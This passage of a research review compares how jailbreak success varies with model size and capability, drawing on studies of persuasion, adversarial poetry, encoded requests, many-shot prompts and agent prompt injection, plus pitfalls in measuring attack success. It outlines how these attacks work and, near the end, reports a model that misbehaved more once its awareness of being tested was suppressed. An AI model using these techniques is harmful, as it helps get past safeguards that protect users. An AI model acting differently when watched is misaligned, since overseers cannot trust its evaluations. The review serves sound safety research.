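In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) report results in the opposite direction. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each of 300 harmful questions, drawn from ten categories, with six techniques from the list of 40, then translated the prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. A Google model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. The main experiment used five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, including two built for Indian languages, Nanda (mainly Hindi and English) and Sarvam-M.

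To check whether the attack also worked on larger and commercial models, the researchers tested it on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini in one category, physical harm. The table gives the attack success rate per prompt for that category only.

| Model | Parameters | Four languages | Hindi only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 81.5% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 82.9% | 85.0% |
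| Nanda | 10 billion | 38.9% | 78.3% |
| Sarvam-M | 24 billion | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 46.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Not published | 46.1% | 34.8% |

Mondal and colleagues correctly conclude that the vulnerability persists in larger models, but Llama 3.3 70B gave way far less often than four of the five smaller models. The fifth, Nanda, looks like an exception only when its results in all four languages are combined. In Hindi, the only one of the four that featured heavily in its training, persuasion succeeded 78.3% of the time, about as often as on the other small models.

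The figure for GPT-4o mini is less reliable. Each combination of language and technique should have 30 answers, but many of the model's published percentages are impossible with 30. For example, 36.36% fits 8 out of 22. Some answers seem to be missing, which could have moved the average in either direction.

The Llama results conflict. In SORRY-Bench, the 70B model complied more than the 8B model, but in IndicSafeEval it complied much less, in all four languages. Both tests compared the same sizes, so parameter count alone can't explain both results. In IndicSafeEval, the 70B model was a later release than the 8B model, and Meta may have changed the training in between. The tests also used different languages and topics. Still, a reversal this large fits the view of Mazeika and colleagues that training matters more than scale.

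IndicSafeEval can't show whether persuasion raised the ASR more or less on the larger models, because Mondal and colleagues tested plain requests on only three of the small ones. Across the four languages and ten categories, persuasion raised the ASR by 39.1 points on Qwen 3 8B, 31.6 on Gemma 3 4B and 11.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had already answered many of the plain requests, which left less room for an increase, so its low figure doesn't mean that it resisted persuasion.

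Nanda's results across all ten categories fit the idea that understanding makes a model easier to persuade. The attack succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi, the language Nanda knew best, compared with 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. All three figures come from the same model with the same safety training.

Mondal and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a model with a poor command of a language gives short or muddled answers that a judge won't rate as harmful. Another of their experiments supports this. They gave a model Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, and telling it to answer in English raised the attack success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%, with the persuasion unchanged. So at least some of the apparent resistance in weaker languages comes from the model struggling to write a harmful answer.

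### The Wharton studies

Most of these experiments compare a persuasive rewrite with a bare request. Meincke and colleagues instead compared each persuasive prompt with a matched control. They based the persuasive prompts on the seven principles of influence developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers. In the pair for authority, for example, the prompts differed mainly in the standing of the person behind the request.

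In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers. Across 28,000 conversations, they asked it for either an insult or help making a regulated drug. It complied in 33% of the control conversations and 72% of those that used persuasion.

The larger 2026 study tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Meincke and colleagues always asked for help making a regulated substance, using six substances from different drug categories. They held 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type (3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000 in total). Newer models often give part of an answer, so a language model judge sorted replies into no, partial and full compliance. Its ratings agreed well with those of two people.

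Behind the average rise from 35.3% to 51.3% were large differences between the principles. Each row of the table covers 18,000 conversations.

| Principle | What it draws on | Control | With persuasion | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier, easier step | 47% | 83% | +36 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | +22 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | +19 |
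| Authority | The standing of an expert | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Liking | Praise and goodwill | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour to return | 24% | 31% | +7 |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and in 19 of them by more than chance would explain. This is the strongest evidence so far that persuasion itself makes current models more likely to comply. The effect appeared in models from three companies with different approaches to safety.

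The controls all made the same six requests to the same three models, but compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the surrounding wording. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average persuasion effect. In the earlier study, compliance with the drug request ranged even more widely across controls, from 0.7% to 99.9%. When a test compares persuasive prompts only with bare requests, readers can easily attribute to persuasion an effect that other wording would also have produced. This applies to the effects in HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and IndicSafeEval.

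The fall from 39 points to 16 could mean that more capable models resist persuasion better. Meincke and colleagues say that reasoning models are more resistant, and they attribute the smaller effect to two changes. The earlier model was smaller and didn't reason, and one of its two requests, the insult, was easy. The insult can't explain much of the fall, because compliance with the drug request alone rose from 38.5% to 76.5% in the earlier test, an effect of 38 points.

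The choice of request seems to matter. In the first study, Meincke and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini five other requests, three for insults and two for help with drugs. The effect over those 70,000 conversations was 28 points, 11 points smaller than with the original requests on the same model. That difference is nearly half of the fall between the two studies.

The baselines can't show a trend either. For the 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues tested a long list of substances in a pilot and kept only those for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This left room for an effect to appear, but it also partly determined the 35.3% baseline, so its closeness to the earlier study's 33% is not evidence of whether models have become safer.

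The 2026 study also cannot isolate the effect of capability, because it tested three of their developers' smaller, cheaper models and no larger models from the same developers. Any difference between GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could come from their developers' safety training. All three models also reasoned before answering, which may itself offer some protection.

The closest thing to a test of model size is a pilot that Meincke and colleagues ran on GPT-4o, the larger version of the model they tested first. Persuasion increased compliance in only half of the cases. In the others, the model complied almost always or almost never, with or without persuasion. In a summary, this lack of effect might be mistaken for resistance, even where the model complied nearly 100% of the time.

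### Different models respond to different principles

Models differ in which persuasion techniques work best on them, so a comparison between two models can depend on the technique used. Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, had an uncensored model rewrite 520 harmful requests according to Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, then tried the rewritten requests on six open models. They ranked the principles for each model by how much harmful information its answers contained.

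Scarcity was the most effective principle against Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority against Gemma and Phi-4, and unity against DeepSeek-R1. Authority was the least effective against Llama 3, and reciprocity was the least effective against the other five. Vicuna and Llama 2 had almost the same ranking, with only liking and commitment swapped. Vicuna was built from a Llama model, so a shared origin may affect which principles work. But Llama 3, a later generation from the same company as Llama 2, had a quite different ranking.

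In the same study, Llama 3 complied with 20.0% of the plain requests and Llama 2 with 1.5%. With persuasion, the rates rose to 45.8% and 27.7%. The newer model was more compliant in both cases, but persuasion added about 26 percentage points for each model. Part of each increase came from extra attempts, because the attacker had seven tries at each request with persuasion and only one without.

These rankings may not hold with different prompts. Meincke and colleagues caution that their effects varied a good deal with the wording. Commitment worked best in their 2026 study, but Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues found it among the three weakest principles for every model they tested. Meincke's team had the model answer an easier question in an earlier turn, whereas Alizadeh Noughabi's team put the principle into a single rewritten prompt.

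Whether a larger model seems easier to persuade can depend on the technique tested. In SORRY-Bench, expert endorsement raised compliance by 27 points in both Llama 3 models, while misrepresentation raised it by 29 points in the smaller model and 45 in the larger.

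## Which other attacks work better on larger models?

Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families, so larger models don't seem to be easier to jailbreak in general. But some attacks succeed only if the target can do something difficult, such as understanding a disguised request, learning a code or finishing a task with several steps. A model that can't do this gives no harmful answer, so it looks safe. If persuasion is an attack of this kind, it should work better as models improve, at least up to a point.

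### Harmful requests in verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests rewritten as poems, each sent once to 25 models from nine developers. The 20 handwritten poems got harmful answers 62% of the time. When a model turned 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, the average attack success rate per prompt rose from 8% to 43%.

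Smaller models in the GPT-5 and Claude families gave harmful answers less often than larger ones. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for seven families, with the smallest or lightest model first. Each handwritten poem accounts for 5 percentage points of the ASR.

| Family | Models | 20 poems (%) | 1,200 requests, prose (%) | Same requests, verse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, GPT-5 | 0, 5, 10 | 0.8, 2.2, 1.1 | 1.5, 3.7, 6.1 |
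| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 10, 45, 35 | 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 | 0.6, 9.7, 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75, 90, 100 | 8.7, 7.8, 10.2 | 64.8, 65.8, 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 20b, 120b | 65, 50 | 3.9, 0.8 | 23.3, 8.9 |
| Llama 4 | Scout, Maverick | 70, 70 | 11.5, 5.1 | 49.6, 43.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 32B, Max | 70, 90 | 9.7, 2.9 | 69.1, 55.4 |
| Grok 4 | Fast, Grok 4 | 45, 35 | 7.8, 16.0 | 35.6, 34.4 |

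GPT-5 answered only two more of the handwritten poems than GPT-5 nano did. The 1,200 requests give much better evidence, with a gap of 4.7 points, plus or minus about 1.5. Almost all of that gap comes from the verse, since both models answered about 1% of the prose versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also clearly more resistant than the larger Claude models, although Sonnet 4.5 was less resistant than Opus 4.1, which is larger but older.

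The other families don't support a general rule. On the 1,200 requests in verse, the larger model was safer in the gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 families, and the three Gemini models' results were too close to rank. Bisconti and colleagues describe the Grok family as following the GPT-5 trend, but their figures show a slight trend in the opposite direction. They also found that a model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size did.

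They offer two hypotheses about why smaller models might resist. Smaller models may be worse at figurative language and so miss the request in the poem, or they may fall back on refusing when a prompt looks strange. The published figures can't distinguish between these hypotheses, because a refusal and an answer that misses the point both count as safe. The first hypothesis also has to account for the results from open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. These models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 80% of the handwritten poems, so a model evidently doesn't have to be very large to understand these poems.

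In a follow-up, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for the feature of verse that makes the attack work. They studied one open model, Qwen3-14B, whose attack success rate was 10% for prose requests and 47% for the same requests in verse. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they removed rhyme, metre, metaphor and other devices from the poems and added them to the prose. On average, changing one device altered whether the answer was safe in only about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme turned seven of 30 refusals into harmful answers, but this was because making the prose rhyme had meant replacing words the model had learned to refuse.

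Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single device makes the attack work, and that it succeeds when a prompt is odd in several ways at once and avoids the explicit vocabulary that triggers refusals. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's attention patterns, which record how much weight it gives to each part of the prompt. The classifiers could tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but could tell whether the answer would be harmful only about two-thirds of the time. This suggests that the model processes verse differently from prose, but that the difference does little to make it refuse. On this account, a model must be capable enough to read the poem, and beyond that the attack depends on what safety training left out. The follow-up tested only one model, so it can't show whether that changes with size.

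Between the poetry study and this follow-up, the same group hid harmful material in short science-fiction tales and asked 26 models for a literary analysis (*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). On the ten most successful tales, the ASR was 71.8% for large models, 72.3% for medium-sized models and 66.4% for small models. The group describes this as no substantial effect of size. The result fits the idea that decoding matters, because the harmful material is in fairly ordinary prose and even a small model can pick it out. But the tales also differ from the poems in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

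### Contrasts and long lists of examples

*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) found a more consistent size effect. In this attack, the user asks the model a harmless question and then asks it to contrast its answer with the opposite. Sachdeva and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of five families, using 50 harmful requests from each of three datasets. On average, the larger models were more vulnerable by about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on the three datasets.

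The pooled datasets contain 750 answers from the smaller models and 750 from the larger ones. If the answers were independent, an average gap of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 5, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the five pairs compared two sizes of the same model (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3). The fifth compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, which is from a later generation and had different safety training.

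Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the gap to larger models being better at following instructions and reasoning about opposites. They didn't test this directly, but one of their defences offers a clue. Telling models to work out the intent of a request before answering, and to refuse if it was malicious, cut the average ASR from 73% to zero on GPT-4o and from 58% to 13% on the much smaller Phi-3 mini. GPT-4o could evidently recognise the attack when told to look for it, but often didn't unprompted. The defence also warned the models specifically against harmful contrasts, so it gave them more help than a general reminder to be careful would have.

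Many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, rather than on decoding. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that the attack's effectiveness grows with the number of examples, following a power law up to hundreds of examples. The attack was also often more effective on larger models, which tend to be better at in-context learning.

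In a simple form, the law says that if *p* is the probability of a particular harmful answer and *n* is the number of examples, then

−log *p* ≈ *C* × *n*^(−α),

where *C* and α depend on the model and the task. A larger α means that the model learns faster from the examples. Suppose α is one half and four examples give a harmful answer a probability of 1 in 10,000. Sixteen examples would then raise it to 1 in 100, and 64 to 1 in 10. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, so a fairly small model can learn from the examples too. Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training usually increased the number of examples needed but didn't stop the attack at every length.

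### A code the model must learn first

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) tested an attack that teaches the target model a made-up code and then sends the harmful request in that code. The attacker can vary the code's difficulty, so the experiment directly shows how the attack's success depends on the model's skill.

For the smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the ASR rose and then fell as the code became harder. With an easy code, they could read the request and usually refused. With a harder one, they could still answer but refused less often. With the hardest codes, they produced nonsense, and the ASR fell to zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that translating uses up so much of a model's capacity that it becomes worse at other tasks, including spotting unsafe requests. In support of this, the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice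 test, fell steadily as the codes became harder.

A code that is too hard for a weak model to follow may be the right difficulty for attacking a stronger one. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that the attack gets stronger with scale. They base this on tests of 35 requests, with six attempts each, in which the more capable model in a family (by MMLU score) had the higher ASR at its most vulnerable setting. That model also kept more of its general ability at that setting, so a successful attack could produce a more knowledgeable answer.

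The paper's larger test gave mixed results. It used all 320 harmful requests from a HarmBench test set, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

| Model | Attempts per request | ASR, share of 320 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable of the three Claude models, but Claude 3 Opus was less vulnerable than the much smaller Haiku. GPT-4o resisted slightly better than GPT-4o mini despite facing more attempts. On a separate set of 50 requests, the GPT gap was wider, with an ASR of 88% for the mini model and 66% for GPT-4o, although this time the mini model faced more attempts. There is good evidence that harder codes work better against stronger models, but only weak evidence that stronger models are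 more vulnerable overall, at least once the attacker has chosen a suitable code for each.

Huang and colleagues also used models as filters that checked the encoded conversation for unsafe content. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking almost everything, including 96% of harmless requests. This resembles the second hypothesis about poetry, that a weaker model rejects whatever it finds strange. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was capable enough to use the code and blocked no harmless requests, but it missed most of the harmful ones, reducing the ASR by only 10 points, from 73.8%.

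### Planted instructions

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. It measured each model's capability as the share of ordinary tasks the model completed when it was not under attack.

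More capable models tended to be easier to attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues call a form of inverse scaling. They note that this may not be surprising, because weak models often tried to follow the planted instruction but failed, and an attack counted as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal. Even GPT-4o, one of the best agents in the test, never completed an attack that required it to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information, though it often did one of the two.

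*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) includes a weak model that looks safe. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 4.2% of the time. But under attack the model completed the user's own task only 24.9% of the time, so the low attack success rate is weak evidence that it can resist a planted instruction.

Newer results on the same benchmark look quite different. In 2024, a general-purpose attack succeeded on GPT-4o 47.7% of the time, when no agent could complete more than 66% of the ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which completed 89.5% of those tasks, and a fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without any added defence. Lack of skill can't explain this low success rate, but developers had had two years to train against published attacks. An attack that adapted to its target did somewhat better, succeeding 8.2%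 of the time even with a filter in place.

Two public competitions give broader evidence because people could adapt their attacks to each model. The first, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but not consistently. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it wasn't proportionally more robust. The smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but quite different attack success rates.

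*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31, with a *p*-value of 0.3. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but with 13 models a correlation this weak could easily be chance.

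Within the Claude 4.5 family, the larger models were more robust, with an ASR of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. This is the opposite of the AgentDojo trend. The effect of size can also differ between attacks within the same family, since Haiku 4.5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.5 in the poetry study.

Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable open model, worked on Opus. If a lack of skill still limited these attacks, those that worked on the best models should often have failed on weaker ones. By this point, all the models seem to have been capable enough to carry out the attacks, and to have differed mainly in how well they resisted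 them.

### Success can rise and then fall

These results make more sense if an attack has to get past two obstacles. The model must be able to do what the attacker wants, and it must fail to refuse. Let *u* be the probability that the model can understand and carry out the request, and *r* the probability that it then refuses. The attack success rate is

ASR = *u* × (1 − *r*).

If *u* rises before *r* does, the ASR rises and then falls. For example, three hypothetical models, from least to most capable, might have values of 10%, 80% and 100% for *u* and 10%, 30% and 90% for *r*. Their ASRs would be 9%, 56% and 10%. The first and third look about equally safe, but only the third usually recognises what is wrong with the request. A study would find inverse scaling if it compared the first two models and the opposite if it compared the last two.

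Researchers have seen parts of this curve. Huang and colleagues found that attack success rose and then fell as they changed the difficulty of the code while keeping the model the same. In the prompt injection results, success was high on capable models in 2024 and much lower on a more capable one in 2026, but the models and their safety training changed together. None of these studies measures both the rise and the fall for a fixed attack within one model family.

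The fall in attack success isn't automatic, either. Greater capability may let a model recognise a disguised request, but someone still has to train or instruct it to look for the disguise and refuse. GPT-4o resisted contrastive questions only when told to consider the user's intent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed most of the encoded requests even when checking for harm was its only task. An attacker can also use a harder code against a better model, which keeps the attack near its peak effectiveness.

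Plain-language persuasion needs little decoding, because even an indirect prompt is still ordinary prose that small models can follow. It worked well on Llama-2 7B in the 2024 study and on the even smaller Gemma 3 in the tests by Mondal and colleagues. GPT-3.5 could certainly understand most of what the persuasive prompts asked for, so a lack of decoding skill is unlikely to explain any difference between it and GPT-4. The main exceptions are prompts in languages that a model barely knows and rewrites so vague that a weaker model misses the request.

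The results for poems and codes are therefore weak evidence that stronger models are easier to persuade. Many-shot jailbreaking is a closer parallel, because it uses plain language and still often works better on larger models. Larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, so they might also respond more strongly to the reasons in a persuasive prompt. But the many-shot results only show that larger models follow a repeated pattern more readily, which is different from being persuaded by an argument.

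## How much of the difference comes from the way success is measured?

Two careful studies can disagree about which of the same two models is easier to persuade, because the number of attempts and the judge's rule for what counts as success affect weak and strong models differently.

### The number of attempts

Suppose each prompt works with a fixed probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* prompts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

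1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Here is what that gives for two invented models:

| Attempts per request | Model with *p* = 1% | Model with *p* = 2% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 40 | 33% | 55% | 22 |
| 400 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 2 |

If one model were twice as vulnerable as another to every prompt, a study could report a gap of 1, 22 or 2 percentage points, depending on how many attempts it allowed. At 400 attempts, the most that Zeng and colleagues allowed, the gap would be about 2 points, which is the size of the gap they found.

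The formula can shrink a gap but not reverse it. The gap can reverse when some requests are harder than others. Suppose each prompt has a 10% chance of working on model C, whatever the request. On model D, it has a 30% chance for half of the requests and no chance for the rest. D looks less safe after one attempt, with an average success rate of 15% against 10% for C. After 40 attempts, C looks much less safe, at 99% against 50%.

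Chouldechova and colleagues saw part of this mechanism in two Llama 2 models. They varied how randomly the models chose their words and collected 49 answers to each request at each setting. The share of single answers that the judge called harmful stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another with one attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth.

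The outcomes of real attempts are related, although the formula treats them as independent. If forty prompts for a request have failed, the next is likely to fail too, because the model probably refuses that request reliably. Prompts that share a technique tend to fail for the same reason, and some attackers revise each prompt after seeing the last answer. Across a whole test set, Feng and colleagues therefore expect the share of requests that still fail after *N* attempts to follow a power law, *C* × *N*^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success. If α is 0.4 and 67% of requests still fail after 40 attempts, 27% would still fail after 400. The simple formula with *p* at 1% also gives 67% after 40 attempts, but only 2% after 400. A comparison of two models after many attempts therefore mostly reflects how many requests each one almost always refuses.

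Extra attempts also help an attacker who uses no persuasion. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in their original wording. None succeeded on a single attempt, but over 100 attempts half of the requests got at least one answer that their strictest judge counted as harmful. The researchers put the figure at about 42% after reading the answers informally themselves. So some of the 92% that Zeng and colleagues reported for Llama-2 7B over ten trials may have come from the number of tries. A study has to repeat the plain request as often as the attack to isolate the effect of persuasion.

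### What the judge counts

Some judges count any clear attempt to help as a success, as the main rule in HarmBench did. Others count only a fully detailed harmful answer, as Zeng and colleagues did by accepting only the top score. Suppose a weaker model tries to help with 60% of persuasive requests and gives full detail in 30% of those tries, while a stronger model tries with 40% of requests and gives full detail in 90% of its tries. The weaker model would look easier to persuade under the first rule (60% against 40%), but the stronger model would under the second (36% against 18%).

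| Rule | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Any clear attempt counts | 60% | 40% |
| Only full detail counts | 18% | 36% |

The weaker model is easier to persuade, but the strict rule makes the stronger one look twice as vulnerable. The rule is reasonable for estimating how much an attacker could gain, but it is a poor measure of persuasion because the result depends on the model's skill as well as its willingness to answer.

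*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 250 attack prompts each. When partly and fully harmful answers both counted as successes, the attack success rate was 30.8% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 20.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. When only fully harmful answers counted, Phi-4 had the higher rate, at 2.8% compared with 1.2% for Llama 3.2. Those rates represent only seven and three answers, and Phi-4 was also the judge, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

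Even with the same judge, the measured attack success rate depends on the cutoff score. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 1,040 answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. Labels based on the lower cutoff also matched a human reader's much better.

Judges also make plain errors, which can affect one model more than another. Niloy and Rahaman also used a crude judge that looked for refusal phrases, and it gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of that gap arose because the judge recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks. With a judge that assessed the content, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

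Better judges can still disagree about which model is weaker. Wan and colleagues gave eight of them identical answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to an attack with gibberish suffixes:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's judge | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

HarmBench's judge missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews, while the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The other six judges scored the two models within a point of each other, so such a reversal isn't typical. Nguyen and colleagues tested persuasive prompts on three small models and scored the answers with three very different judges. Vicuna was always the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least, although the average attack success rate ranged from 7% to 62%.

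A judge with high overall accuracy can still produce this bias. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give harmful answers half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates of harmful answers can still be 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, but 76% and 16% of the second model's. Repeated attempts increase the effect of false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then over 120 independent attempts per request it will record at least one success on about 70% of requests to a model that never gives a harmful answer.

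### Jailbreaks that weaken the answer

The best-known attempt to score quality as well as compliance is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built after finding that many reported successes were vague or incoherent. Their judge, a language model with written instructions, gives each answer

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

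where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. They compared it with the median of five human ratings on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new judge was on average within about 0.01 of the human scores, while a search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48.

Souly and colleagues explain the gap by showing that jailbreaks often make a model less able as well as less cautious. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the plain requests anyway. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score when wrapped around harmless questions from MMLU. Souly and colleagues name persuasive prompts and PAIR as exceptions that do produce useful answers.

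The "jailbreak tax", a term from a 2025 paper called *The Jailbreak Tax*, is the share of a model's usefulness that is lost when a jailbreak works. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. If harmful answers suffer in the same proportion, a judge that scores quality will rate Opus as more vulnerable even when both models comply equally often. The effect is probably smaller for persuasion, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used codes, and every model more capable than Haiku lost less than a tenth of its accuracy to the others, such as role-play.

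However, a small model can score low because it refuses requests rather than because it lacks skill. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a set of requests based on US crimes, reports that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of the time, depending on the attack. When it complied, its answers could be as specific as those of larger models. These refusal rates may include some failed attempts to help, because every answer with the lowest harm score was counted as a refusal.

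Newer judges are meant to improve on StrongREJECT. Before scoring an answer, *JailMeter* (2026) removes material that the jailbreak added to it, on the grounds that this noise distorts StrongREJECT's scores. But *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges, including JailMeter, with human labels and found that a judge called JADES did best. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge also agreed well with people.

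### Comparing unlike models

Even a perfect judge can't separate the effects of capability and safety training when two commercial models differ in both. In the prompt injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini. Yuan and colleagues also found that unsafe answers from models trained to give safe partial answers were usually less severe than those from models trained to refuse. A judge that counts only severe failures could therefore make such a model look harder to persuade even if it gives in just as often.

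Some services also put filters around the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A tester who treated them as two models could mistake the effect of the safeguards for a difference in resistance to persuasion. Instructions that the user never sees have a similar effect. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic says that safety instructions on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

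The choice of attacks and requests can also favour one model. For example, Zeng and colleagues developed their attack writer against GPT-3.5. Old request sets are a problem because a newer model may have learned to refuse those particular requests without becoming harder to persuade in general. AdvBench, from 2023, was the most reused set in the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, and 24 of its 520 requests are for the same kind of weapon instructions.

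Other request sets count some reasonable answers as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity from one large jailbreak study and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that avoids needless refusals would score badly on such a set.

A capable model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment in which researchers weakened internal signals linked to noticing tests and monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, the model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models whose signals were left alone. The problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique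 by cheema (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The critique also notes that Anthropic gave little idea of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

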